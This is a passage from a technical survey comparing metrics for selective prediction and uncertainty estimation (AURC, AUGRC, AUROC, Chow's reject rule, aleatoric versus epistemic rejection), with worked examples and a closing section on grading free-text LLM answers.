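| 70% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Score 2 is the better choice if the model needs to handle less than half of the inputs, and score 1 is better if it needs to handle between 60 and 90 percent. Summary numbers for the same model can rank the two scores differently only when the curves cross. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that, for two models of equal accuracy, one model's risk–coverage curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its ROC curve is too.

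### When the models differ

Ding and colleagues also showed how AUROC can mislead when models differ in accuracy. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and made worse versions by turning its $m$ least confident correct predictions into errors. Increasing $m$ never improves accuracy at any threshold.

| $m$, out of 10,000 | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
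| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

AUROC improves as the network gets worse, because the added errors are easy to detect. This matters because many methods for estimating confidence also change how the network trains. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) agree with Ashukha and colleagues that each model then has its own detection problem. They recommend AURC as the main metric because it penalises a method both for the errors it causes and for those it fails to detect.

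Galil and colleagues, who compared 523 image classifiers, took the opposite view. They wanted to know which architectures are good at giving wrong predictions lower confidence than right ones, but an improvement in AURC may come from accuracy alone. They illustrate this with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95 percent of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. By the formulas above, A has an AURC of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.5, while B has an AURC of about 0.23 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who can skip any trade would do better with B, and would never lose money by trading only when its confidence is 0.6, but someone who has to predict most share prices needs A.

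AURC and AUGRC are therefore suitable for choosing between complete systems, each with its own model and score, if the systems are tested on the same data and averaging over all coverages makes sense. AUROC measures only how well a score separates one model's errors from its correct predictions, so it is safest when the candidates share a predictor, as in the comparisons of credal measures. Normalized AURC makes results easier to compare across models with different error rates, but like AUROC it does not show whether a method has made the model less accurate.

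When the candidate measures share a predictor, accuracy is a constant in the closed form, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank the measures in the same order. For this reason, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which tests confidence scores on rare-disease diagnosis and related tasks, does not count AUGRC as an independent check. A paper that reports both metrics for several measures on one ensemble therefore has only one piece of evidence about their order.

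### Thirteen scores ranked twice

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of area matters in practice. They ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and again by AUGRC on six image datasets from a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. The scores included the highest predicted probability, the entropy of the prediction, and mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off. Traub and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, ranked the scores on every sample and averaged the ranks. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

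On the original test set of BREEDS, a dataset of object photographs, one score rose from seventh place under AURC to second under AUGRC, and another fell from fourth to ninth. On CAMELYON-17, a dataset of tissue images, all 13 scores kept their ranks. Significance tests on the bootstrap samples indicated that each ranking was stable. But the samples for each ranking all come from one test set, so a few unusual images can influence hundreds of them.

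A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how much a few images can affect AURC. DeepGamblers, which trains the network to assign some probability to abstaining when it is uncertain, had higher accuracy and AUROC than the entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, four very confident ones produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 0.27. For both methods, the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore penalise a model most heavily for errors on images whose labels are unreliable.

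This is a strong practical argument against AURC on datasets with noisy labels. The more general argument, that AURC violates monotonicity, is weaker than it sounds. Traub and colleagues require a metric to improve whenever either accuracy or AUROC, their measure of ranking quality, improves and the other stays fixed. AURC fails that requirement but satisfies another kind of monotonicity, because correcting an error or moving it to a less confident place always lowers AURC. Going from score 2 to score 1 in the ten-input example moves one error up four places and the other down four. These moves cancel out under one of the two metrics but not the other, and whether they should cancel out depends on what the user intends to do with the model.

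### The case for AURC at low coverage

Suppose a clinic lets a model clear only the 10 percent of scans it is most confident about and sends the rest to a radiologist. Only the model's errors in that 10 percent matter, but AUGRC gives them little weight. It uses generalized risk, which is coverage times selective risk, so a selective risk of 20 percent counts as 0.02 at 10 percent coverage and 0.18 at 90 percent coverage, whereas AURC counts it as 0.20 at both.

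Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, chose excess AURC over AUGRC as their main metric because AUGRC gives less weight to low coverage, the region they wanted to study. They add that classifiers with equal AUROCs can differ in how concentrated their confident errors are. They tested ten classifiers of Android malware, along with four configurations of a separate rejection method, over 30 months of new apps. The choice between AUGRC and excess AURC made little difference in their data, since the two metrics' rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

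Their simulated deployment, however, has high coverage, near 88 percent. It refers about 400 apps a month to analysts, on average 11.7 percent of arrivals, and accepts the rest. At that coverage, an accepted error does the same harm whether it ranks first or in the middle. Herzog and colleagues report separate results at this quota, including the share of errors among the 400 most uncertain apps, which bear more directly on the analysts' work than either area does.

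AURC also does not always identify the better model for low coverage. Galil and colleagues compare an EfficientNet with a vision transformer on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The EfficientNet had the better accuracy and the better AURC, but its selective accuracy did not exceed 95 percent at any coverage. The transformer exceeded 95 percent at every coverage below one half. If the intended coverages are known, it makes sense to average the risk over only those. Galil and colleagues give a formula for this, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC. If the user has fixed a required accuracy, the largest coverage that achieves it is more informative than any area under a curve.

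### Ties, endpoints and small samples

Two programs can compute different AURCs from the same predictions. Jaeger and colleagues examined two public implementations and found a fault in each. One treated every input as a separate step on the curve, even when many had the same confidence, so its result depended on the arbitrary order of tied inputs. This adds considerable noise when a neural network assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to many inputs, as often happens.

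The second implementation had no proper endpoint at low coverage. Suppose a score gives its top value to half of the inputs, and 4 percent of those are errors. No threshold can accept fewer than half of the inputs, and the implementation let the risk drop to zero below that point. That stretch should add 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to the area, so the implementation favoured scores with large ties at the top. Jaeger and colleagues extend the last risk value to zero coverage and join the points for distinct confidence values with straight lines.

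Herzog and colleagues instead average over all orders within a tie, as does *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that abstain. This can give a different AURC from the straight lines. If the more confident half of a large test set has no errors and the other half is one tie with 20 percent errors, the straight line gives an AURC of 0.025 and the average over orders gives 0.031.

AUGRC also depends on how the area is computed. In the ten-input example, the table sums the risk after each acceptance and gives 0.11, while the closed form gives 0.10 because it corresponds to straight lines between the points. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that the sum exceeds the straight-line area by the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, which here is 0.2/20 = 0.01. The difference is the same for all scores on one predictor, but it can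 change the result of a close comparison between models with different error rates.

A test set is also only a sample. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the value that AURC approaches as the sample grows. This value is the average loss with each input weighted by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of the population with equal or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it averages 1 over the population. In a sample of $n$, the usual formula gives the most confident input a weight of $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. For ten inputs this is 2.93, and dividing by ten gives the 0.293 from the example.

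Zhou and colleagues prove that this estimator is generally biased but converges, with an error that shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. A second estimator they study replaces $G$ with the input's rank divided by $n+1$. It would lower the AURC of score 1 from 0.303 to 0.249 and of score 2 from 0.149 to 0.139, so on ten inputs the choice of estimator alone can change the result by almost a fifth. Zhou and colleagues also split test sets of images and product reviews into samples of 8 to 1,024 inputs and compared each estimate with the AURC of the full set. Both estimators came closer to the full-set value as the samples grew. An older approximation called SELE was well below that value, and doubling it, as its inventors had suggested, usually gave a result that was too high.

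Comparing two AUGRCs can require more labels than comparing two accuracies. If two candidates make identical predictions, their accuracies are known to tie before any labels are read, but which has the better AUGRC depends on which predictions are wrong. Kuboyama calculated how many labels are enough to settle such a choice, whatever the remaining labels are. Across 108 comparisons on nine datasets, this took 56 to 57 percent of the labels on average, even when the most useful ones were picked in hindsight. For pretrained image classifiers, a procedure without hindsight needed 68 to 91 percent of 10,000 labels.

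### What the order leaves out

Like the accuracy–rejection curve, these numbers all depend only on the order of the scores, so an increasing transformation does not change them. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every error. Its AUROC is 1 and its AURC is the best possible, but a user who reads 0.98 as a 2 percent risk of error would accept every mistake. Conversely, a score that gives every input a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy is calibrated (its values match the observed frequency of correct predictions), but it cannot separate errors from correct predictions.

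The numbers in this section depend only on how an uncertainty measure ranks inputs, so they leave much of what its definition implies untested. For example, a total-variation value of 0.6 for a credal set is supposed to be a worst-case error probability, but if a faulty program halved every value, each number in this section would stay the same. Rankings also can't show whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total, since squaring one component would break the sum but leave that component's ranking unchanged. Nor can a rank-based test confirm the meaning of a threshold such as "reject above 0.5". *ShiftGuard* reports calibration separately for this reason.

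Jaeger and colleagues reply that selection does not need scores with meaningful values. A user can take validation data, find the threshold that rejects 20 percent of inputs or leaves at most 5 percent errors among those accepted, and apply it to later data. This works as long as the later data resemble the validation data. Guarantees for a chosen threshold need the same condition. In the malware study the data kept changing, and Herzog and colleagues reset the threshold every month using the scores from the previous six months.

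Recalibrating a score usually does little for its ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, find that recalibrating with an increasing function of the score has limited effect on selective performance because it rarely changes the order. Galil and colleagues, however, report large gains in AUROC from temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Both results can hold because, with three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by their highest probability. Take one input with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher top probability, but at a temperature of one half the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, which reverses the order.

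A zero-one loss also counts all errors equally, however serious they are. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even if one makes its serious mistakes with high confidence and the other makes only minor mistakes with high confidence. In a screening programme, swapping a missed tumour and a false alarm in the ranking would not change the result. Including the severity of errors in the loss solves this for AURC and AUGRC, but not for AUROC, which can only be computed from predictions marked right or wrong.

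Scale does matter when an experimenter merges scores from several models into one ranking. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides its data into five parts and rescales the confidences in each with a different temperature. A confidence of 0.9 may then mean different risks in different parts, and the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate AURCs.

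## Which kind of uncertainty an abstention test rewards

The curves and summary numbers in the last two sections depend only on how a score orders the inputs, so some order must give the best expected result. C. K. Chow found that order in 1970 for a classifier that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Let $C(x)$ be 1 if the selector accepts input $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. Accepting costs $T(x)$ on average, so the expected cost over all inputs is

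$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x)\,T(x) + (1-C(x))\,\varepsilon\big] = \varepsilon + \mathbb{E}\big[C(x)\,(T(x)-\varepsilon)\big].$$

Each input contributes its own term, so the selector can decide on each one separately. It should accept where $T(x)$ is below $\varepsilon$ and reject where it is above. In the example, it rejects every input on which the model errs with probability above 0.2.

Chow assumed that the label probabilities are known and that the classifier makes the best possible prediction. The regret is then zero and $T$ equals $A$, so *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) calls this the aleatoric reject option. But the derivation above also holds for poor predictions. For a trained model with imperfect knowledge, the threshold should apply to $T = A + E$, because an error incurs the same loss whether it came from noise or from ignorance.

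If a user fixes the coverage instead of a penalty for rejecting an input, the best selector still uses a threshold on $T$. If a selector accepted an input with a conditional risk of 0.3 and rejected an equally common one with a risk of 0.1, swapping the two would lower the selective risk without changing the coverage.

### From one threshold to the whole curve

Hofman and colleagues extend this to the area under the curve. Let $c_j$ be the conditional risk of the input that the selector accepts in place $j$. The expected area is approximately

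$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,c_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

The right-hand side weights each input as AURC weighted errors in the previous section, with weights $w_j$ that decrease down the ranking. If an input with a higher risk comes before one with a lower risk, swapping them gives the higher risk a smaller weight and reduces the sum. No such swap remains once the risks are in increasing order, so that order minimises the expected area, a result known as the rearrangement inequality.

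With three inputs, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If the inputs' risks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, accepting them from lowest to highest risk gives an expected area of 0.19, and the reverse order gives 0.34. The argument requires only that the weights decrease, so it also applies to AUGRC.

A learner does not know the conditional risks, but it can compute the risk it expects under its own beliefs. Hofman and colleagues define total uncertainty as this expectation, for a learner that predicts with the average $\bar q$ of its second-order distribution. The formula depends on the loss:

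- For log loss, it is the entropy of $\bar q$.
- For Brier loss, it is $1 - \sum_y \bar q(y)^2$.
- For zero-one loss, it is $1 - \max_y \bar q(y)$.

With two classes, all three measures rise as the larger probability falls towards one half, so they rank inputs identically. With three classes, they can disagree. For the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the zero-one measure gives 0.5 and 0.4, while the entropy gives 1 bit and 1.37 bits. A selector should reject the first input before the second if the task is scored by zero-one loss, and the second before the first if it is scored by log loss. The uncertainty measure should therefore use the same loss as the task.

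All three formulas use only the average prediction, so two ensembles with the same average get the same total uncertainty, even if one is unanimous and the other sharply divided. A second-order distribution differs from a single prediction by representing this disagreement, but using the disagreement cannot improve the expected curve if the learner's beliefs are accurate. It can help when the beliefs are wrong, for instance if the average is overconfident mainly on inputs where the members disagree.

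### Matched and unmatched losses in practice

Hofman and colleagues tested this with random forests of 20 trees on two tabular datasets, Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest cover from map data, and Poker Hand. They ranked 10,000 test inputs by each version of total uncertainty and measured the area under the curve of the loss on the accepted inputs. These are the means over three runs, and lower is better:

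| Dataset | Loss in the test | Log-based measure | Brier-based measure | Zero-one-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Covertype | Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Covertype | Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Poker Hand | Log | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| Poker Hand | Brier | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| Poker Hand | Zero-one | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.156 |

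The matched measure has the lowest area in three of the six rows and is within 0.002 of the lowest in the other three. Its advantage is clearest for zero-one loss on Covertype, where the entropy gives an area about 15 percent larger and the standard deviations over runs are at most 0.004. On Poker Hand, the standard deviations are about 0.015, as large as the gap between the entropy and the matched measure. The small reversals in the table do not conflict with the proof, because the proof assumes that a score orders the inputs by their actual expected loss, and a forest of 20 trees only approximates that order.

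The choice of component mattered more than the choice of loss. Using zero-one loss for both the test and the measure, the areas were as follows:

| Dataset | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Poker Hand | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.193 |

Total uncertainty comes first on both datasets, as it should. The aleatoric measure does better than the epistemic one on Covertype but worse on Poker Hand, so results from one dataset alone could mislead a reader about which is better. Tree depth may explain the difference. The forests' trees had a maximum depth of 5 on Covertype and 20 on Poker Hand, and deep trees tend to have few training examples in each leaf. Each tree then assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so most of the forest's uncertainty comes from disagreement between trees, which counts as epistemic.

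Many papers judge a measure of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty by its rejection curve. Hofman and colleagues call this practice "somewhat questionable", since total uncertainty is the right criterion for rejection. One example they cite is the study of credal measures in the binary case by Hüllermeier and colleagues. Hüllermeier is an author of both papers.

### What single labels establish about conditional risk

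The abstention test is a well-justified way to test a measure of conditional risk. The loss on one labelled input is a random draw whose expected value is $T$ at that input. This randomness averages out over many accepted inputs, and their mean loss is an unbiased estimate of their mean conditional risk, as long as nobody used those labels to choose the measure or the threshold. Ordinary test labels can therefore show whether inputs with higher measured uncertainty have a higher $T$ on average.

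Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) prove this for binary classification in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*. On an unlimited test set, a score reaches the maximum AUROC for error detection if and only if it ranks inputs by their true probability of misclassification, apart from cases that have probability zero. Under zero-one loss, the true probability of misclassification is $T$.

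To see why, suppose the model errs with probability $t$ on one input and, independently, with probability $t'$ on another. AUROC counts only pairs with one error and one correct prediction. The model errs only on the first input with probability $t(1-t')$ and only on the second with probability $t'(1-t)$. The difference is $t - t'$, so a score does best by ranking the input with the higher error probability as more uncertain. This reasoning works for any number of classes.

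The paper proves two further theorems about scores that rank inputs by their true error probability. Lowering the threshold on such a score reduces the error rate among the accepted inputs, so a user can reach any error rate that the ranking allows. No other score with this kind of control can accept more of the correct predictions at every target error rate.

For conditional risk, then, only a measure that tracks $T$ can reach the maximum, which proves the second premise of a proxy test, at least for a perfect result. But in practice the maximum is unknown. If half of the inputs have an error probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, a score that separates the halves perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.66. A poor score could have the same AUROC on data where the risks differ more. A test with one label per input can therefore show that one measure ranks risk better than another, but not how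 far either is from the maximum.

Pignet and colleagues also derive a formula meant to relate AUROC to the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), but it is exactly twice the closed form for AUGRC and does not hold for AURC. Ordering by $T$ is still optimal in expectation for AUROC, AURC and AUGRC.

To test the theory, Pignet and colleagues used single labels to compute the AUROC of many scores. They then compared each score's AUROC with how closely its ranking agreed with the true error probabilities. On synthetic data, where those probabilities are known, AUROC and agreement had a correlation of 0.95. For real data, they estimated the probabilities from human annotations. The correlation was 0.996 for 116 image classifiers on a relabelled version of ImageNet, 0.83 for 70 language models that classified texts as positive or negative, and 0.65 for the image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

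The low value on CIFAR-10 may come from measuring agreement with the Kendall correlation, which counts every pair of inputs equally. A pair's effect on AUROC is instead proportional to the difference in risk between the two inputs, as shown above. If annotators nearly all agree on most images, many pairs differ only slightly in risk, and these pairs affect the Kendall correlation much more than the AUROC.

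### Why the components have no such draw

No number computed from the input, the prediction and one observed label has an expected value of $A$ or $E$, so there is no similar quantity for the other two uncertainties.

Suppose the two classes are cat and dog, and let $p$ be the true probability of cat. Any number we compute has a value $g_1$ if the label is cat and $g_0$ if it is dog, so its expected value is $p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0$, a straight line in $p$. The conditional risk of a fixed prediction is also a straight line in $p$, which is why the loss works as a draw for $T$. But $A$ is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, where the label is certain, and positive in between. Under zero-one loss, for example, it is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. A straight line that is zero at both ends is zero everywhere, so no draw for $A$ is possible. No draw for $E$ is possible either, because subtracting it from the loss would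 give a draw for $A$.

Averaging over a group of inputs does not solve this problem. As in the example from Dwork and colleagues, fair coin tosses and an even mix of definite cats and definite dogs both produce each label half the time, although their mean $A$ differs.

A second independent label for the same input helps estimate $A$ for some losses. If cat counts as 1 and dog as 0, half the squared difference between the two labels has an expected value of $p(1-p)$, which is $A$ under squared loss. Under zero-one loss, $A$ is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which has a corner at $p = 1/2$. The expected value of any quantity computed from a fixed number of labels is a polynomial in $p$, and polynomials have no corners, so even a hundred labels per input would give only an approximation of $A$.

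One result in Pignet and colleagues' paper looks like an exception. Their second metric, also computed from single labels, replaces the error in AUROC with a continuous gap, one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed label. They prove that, for two classes and without ties, the best score for this metric is one minus the model's probability for the truly more probable class. That score exceeds one half exactly where the model picks the truly less probable class, which is also where the zero-one regret is positive.

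So single labels can reward a score for finding the model's avoidable mistakes, but the optimal score is still not the regret. Suppose cat has a true probability of 0.55 on one image and 0.95 on another, and the model gives it 0.05 and 0.45. The best score for the metric is 0.95 for the first image and 0.55 for the second, whereas the zero-one regrets are 0.1 and 0.9. The orders differ because the best score depends on the model's confidence in the wrong class, while the regret depends on how much lower that class's true probability is than the other's.

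### Rejecting on regret

In some applications a user does want to reject only where the model's uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Franc and Paplham construct a selector for this purpose, the epistemic reject option. The penalty for a prediction is the model's loss minus the loss of a predictor that uses the true label distribution, and the penalty for a rejection is a constant $\delta$.

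The loss of the better-informed predictor does not depend on what the model predicts, so the model's optimal prediction is the same as before. The penalty is then the expected regret for accepting an input and $\delta$ for rejecting it, so the optimal selector rejects when the expected regret exceeds $\delta$. The true regret is unknown, so the learner averages it over its posterior. This average is the mutual information under log loss and the variance of the predicted mean across plausible models under squared loss.

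This selector accepts a fair coin toss as long as the model knows the coin is fair, since nobody could predict it better. This makes sense when a rejected case goes to somebody who faces the same noise. If that person knows the label distribution and charges $\delta$ for each case, the total loss from rejection is $A + \delta$. By Chow's reasoning, the model should keep the case if $T \le A + \delta$, which is equivalent to $E \le \delta$. If the loss from rejection is the same however noisy the case is, the threshold should be on $T$.

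Franc and Paplham's running example shows that noise can be lowest where the model has almost certainly seen no data. The training inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has variance $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$. This variance falls to its minimum of 0.1 at $x = -8$, eight standard deviations from the centre of the training data, compared with 2.66 at $x = 0$. A selector that uses only aleatoric uncertainty therefore accepts inputs near $x = -8$ before inputs near $x = 0$.

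They tested the selectors on a regression problem with the same noise, in which the true function was a random cubic polynomial. Over 3,000 trials for each training-set size, they measured the area under the curve of average regret on the accepted inputs against coverage. Selection by epistemic uncertainty had the smallest area at every size. With little data, selection by total uncertainty did nearly as well, because most of the total was epistemic. As the data grew, selection by total uncertainty became nearly the same as selection by aleatoric uncertainty, whose regret curve was worse. The learner was given the noise level and the distribution from which the true function was drawn, so the result confirms the theory under ideal conditions that rarely hold for neural networks.

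### Limits on both risk and regret

Paplhám and colleagues combine the two tasks. Their selector should accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the average risk of the accepted inputs below one limit and their average regret below another. They prove that the best selector accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A + \lambda\,E \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between one half and one. The theorem assumes that the mean risk and regret are finite and that exact ties in this score have probability zero.

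The range of $\lambda$ follows from attaching a price to each limit. Let $u \ge 0$ be the price of a unit of risk and $v \ge 0$ the price of a unit of regret, with acceptance of an input worth 1. Each price is zero if its limit has no effect. In the simplest version of the problem, where the limits apply to generalized risk and regret, the selector should accept an input when

$$u\,T + v\,E < 1, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad u\,A + (u+v)\,E < 1.$$

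Dividing by $2u + v$ makes the two weights sum to one and gives $\lambda = (u+v)/(2u+v)$. The selector uses $T$ if only the risk limit matters ($v = 0$, so $\lambda = 1/2$) and $E$ if only the regret limit matters ($u = 0$, so $\lambda = 1$). Paplhám and colleagues show that limits on the ordinary selective averages lead to the same form.

Since regret is part of risk, $E$ never gets less weight than $A$. Ranking by $A$ alone would require $\lambda = 0$, which no combination of the two limits produces. A perfect epistemic measure is therefore optimal for a rejection test that counts regret, but a perfect aleatoric measure is not guaranteed to be optimal for any test in this family.

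### An ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one

Squared loss on a single probability makes the effect of $\lambda$ easy to compute. Let $p$ be the true probability of cat and $q$ the model's, and let the loss be $(y-q)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for cat and 0 for dog. This is half the Brier loss used at the start. Then

$$A = p(1-p), \qquad E = (p-q)^2, \qquad T = A + E.$$

Suppose one photograph is ambiguous and the model's prediction reflects this, with $p = q = 0.5$. The other is clear to people but of a kind that is rare in the model's training data, with $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.60$.

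| | Ambiguous input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk $A$ | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Regret $E$ | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Conditional risk $T$ | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Score at $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Score at $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.1075 |
| Score at $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 0.1225 |

A selector that limits only risk rejects the ambiguous photograph first, and one that limits only regret rejects the unfamiliar one first. The scores are equal when $0.25(1-\lambda) = 0.0475(1-\lambda) + 0.1225\lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 0.2025/0.325 \approx 0.62$. Risk already includes regret, so the order changes once regret is given an additional weight of about 0.65 times the weight on risk.

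A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of input has an average loss of 0.21. Rejecting half of the inputs with a perfect measure of $T$ lowers the loss on the rest to 0.17. Rejecting half with a perfect measure of $E$ raises it to 0.25, which is worse than random rejection, as in the earlier example with coin tosses.

How often this happens depends on the data. If the model makes most of its errors on ambiguous inputs, $A$ and $E$ rise together, and $T$ and $E$ give similar rankings. A later section covers a benchmark that measures regret on images with many human labels.

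### Two classes and zero-one loss

The conflict disappears in the most common binary setting. Suppose there are two classes and a test counts errors. If the model's prediction is wrong with probability $T$, the other class is right with probability $T$. The best possible prediction is wrong with probability $\min(T, 1-T)$, so

$$E = T - \min(T,\,1-T) = \max(0,\; 2T-1).$$

The regret is zero when $T$ is at most one half and rises with $T$ above one half. Ordering inputs by regret therefore never reverses their order by $T$, but it adds ties, because every input on which the model picks the more probable class has zero regret. A selector that orders inputs by $T$ is therefore optimal for regret as well, and a rejection curve on such data cannot distinguish a measure that tracks $T$ from one that tracks $E$ and happens to break ties well.

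These ties violate the assumption behind the theorem on combined limits. Paplhám and colleagues note that the optimal selector may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs.

The result applies only if the regret and the test use the same loss. In the coin-toss example, rejecting inputs by a perfect measure of log-loss regret lowered accuracy on a binary task. Rejecting them by a perfect measure of zero-one regret would have removed the model's avoidable errors first and raised accuracy.

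It also needs exactly two classes. With three, ranking inputs by $T$ can conflict with ranking them by $E$, even under zero-one loss. Suppose the true probabilities on one input are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and the model predicts the first class, so $T$ is 0.66 and $E$ is 0. On another input they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and the model predicts the second class, so $T$ is 0.6 and $E$ is 0.2.

### Why a credal aleatoric score can beat a total one

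In the KEEL experiments of González-García and colleagues, aleatoric measures had slightly better curves than total measures. This is consistent with conditional risk giving the best order, because their measures come from credal sets, and a credal total is not an estimate of the conditional risk.

Suppose there are two classes and the interval $[a, b]$ for the probability of cat lies entirely above one half. The model predicts cat, and its conditional risk, the probability that it errs, is $T = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the true probability of cat. Of the total-variation scores defined earlier, total uncertainty is $1-a$, the highest error probability the interval allows, and aleatoric uncertainty is $1-b$, the lowest. If the interval contains $p$, then $T$ lies between the two scores, and either may be the better predictor of it.

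An ensemble with one outlier favours the best case. Suppose nine of ten members give cat a probability of 0.95 on one image and the tenth gives 0.55. On a second image, the members' probabilities for cat range from 0.65 to 0.70 and average 0.68.

| | Interval | Total | Aleatoric | Error probability by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | [0.55, 0.95] | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Second image | [0.65, 0.70] | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

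If the averages are about right, the second image is riskier. The aleatoric score ranks it as riskier, but the total does not, because a single member determines the worst case for the first image. If that member were the only one that had learned the relevant pattern, the total would rank the images correctly instead.

The aleatoric score wins in this example because its ranking of inputs is closer to that of $T$, so its success is not evidence that the test rewards $A$. Hofman and colleagues computed the total as an average over the learner's beliefs, not a worst case, and in their experiments this total had a lower area than the aleatoric measure for every combination of losses on both datasets. Under zero-one loss, the average is one minus the largest mean probability. It is easy to compute from the members of a credal set and is the natural baseline for any credal score in a rejection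 test.

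## Rejection tests when correctness itself is uncertain

Every rejection test needs a record of which predictions were wrong. For a classifier, a program makes this record by comparing each predicted class with its label. A language model may give the right answer in different words from the reference answer, so marking it requires judging whether the two mean the same. Researchers seldom ask human raters to do this. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used an automatic correctness function, a rule or a model that marks each answer right or wrong. Only 14 of the 61 checked these marks against human judgments.

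### Marking a free-text answer

Many correctness functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives the recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and a cut-off turns it into a mark of correct or incorrect.

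Suppose the question is who composed *The Planets*, and the reference answer is "Gustav Holst".

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Planets was composed by the English composer Gustav Holst | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Gustav Mahler | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the right answer fails and the wrong one passes, and no other cut-off marks both correctly. Requiring full recall does mark both correctly, but a model could meet that requirement by listing several composers.

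The alternative is to have a second language model judge the answer, given the question and the reference. Judges apply different standards. The prompt in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the judge to count a partly correct answer as false. Some judges return a score, which needs a cut-off. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses scores in steps of 0.1 and accepts answers above 0.5, but raises the cut-off to 0.9 for summaries and translations.

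Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is typical of the measures that researchers test against such records. The model answers the same question several times, a second model groups the answers that imply each other, and the measure is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. (The original version weights answers by their probability under the model instead of counting them.) If seven of ten answers name Holst, two Elgar and one Vaughan Williams, the entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten name Mahler, the entropy is zero, although the answer is wrong.

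### The cut-off and the ranking

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that unreliable correctness marks make verdicts on uncertainty measures unreliable too. Their evidence on the cut-off for marking an answer correct comes from *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed LLaMA2-13B's answers to CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. An earlier study had set the cut-off by hand at 0.7. When Liu and colleagues changed only the cut-off, one measure, Ecc(C), moved between the top and bottom of the ranking. This result from one model on one dataset shows that the cut-off can decide a comparison, but not how often it does.

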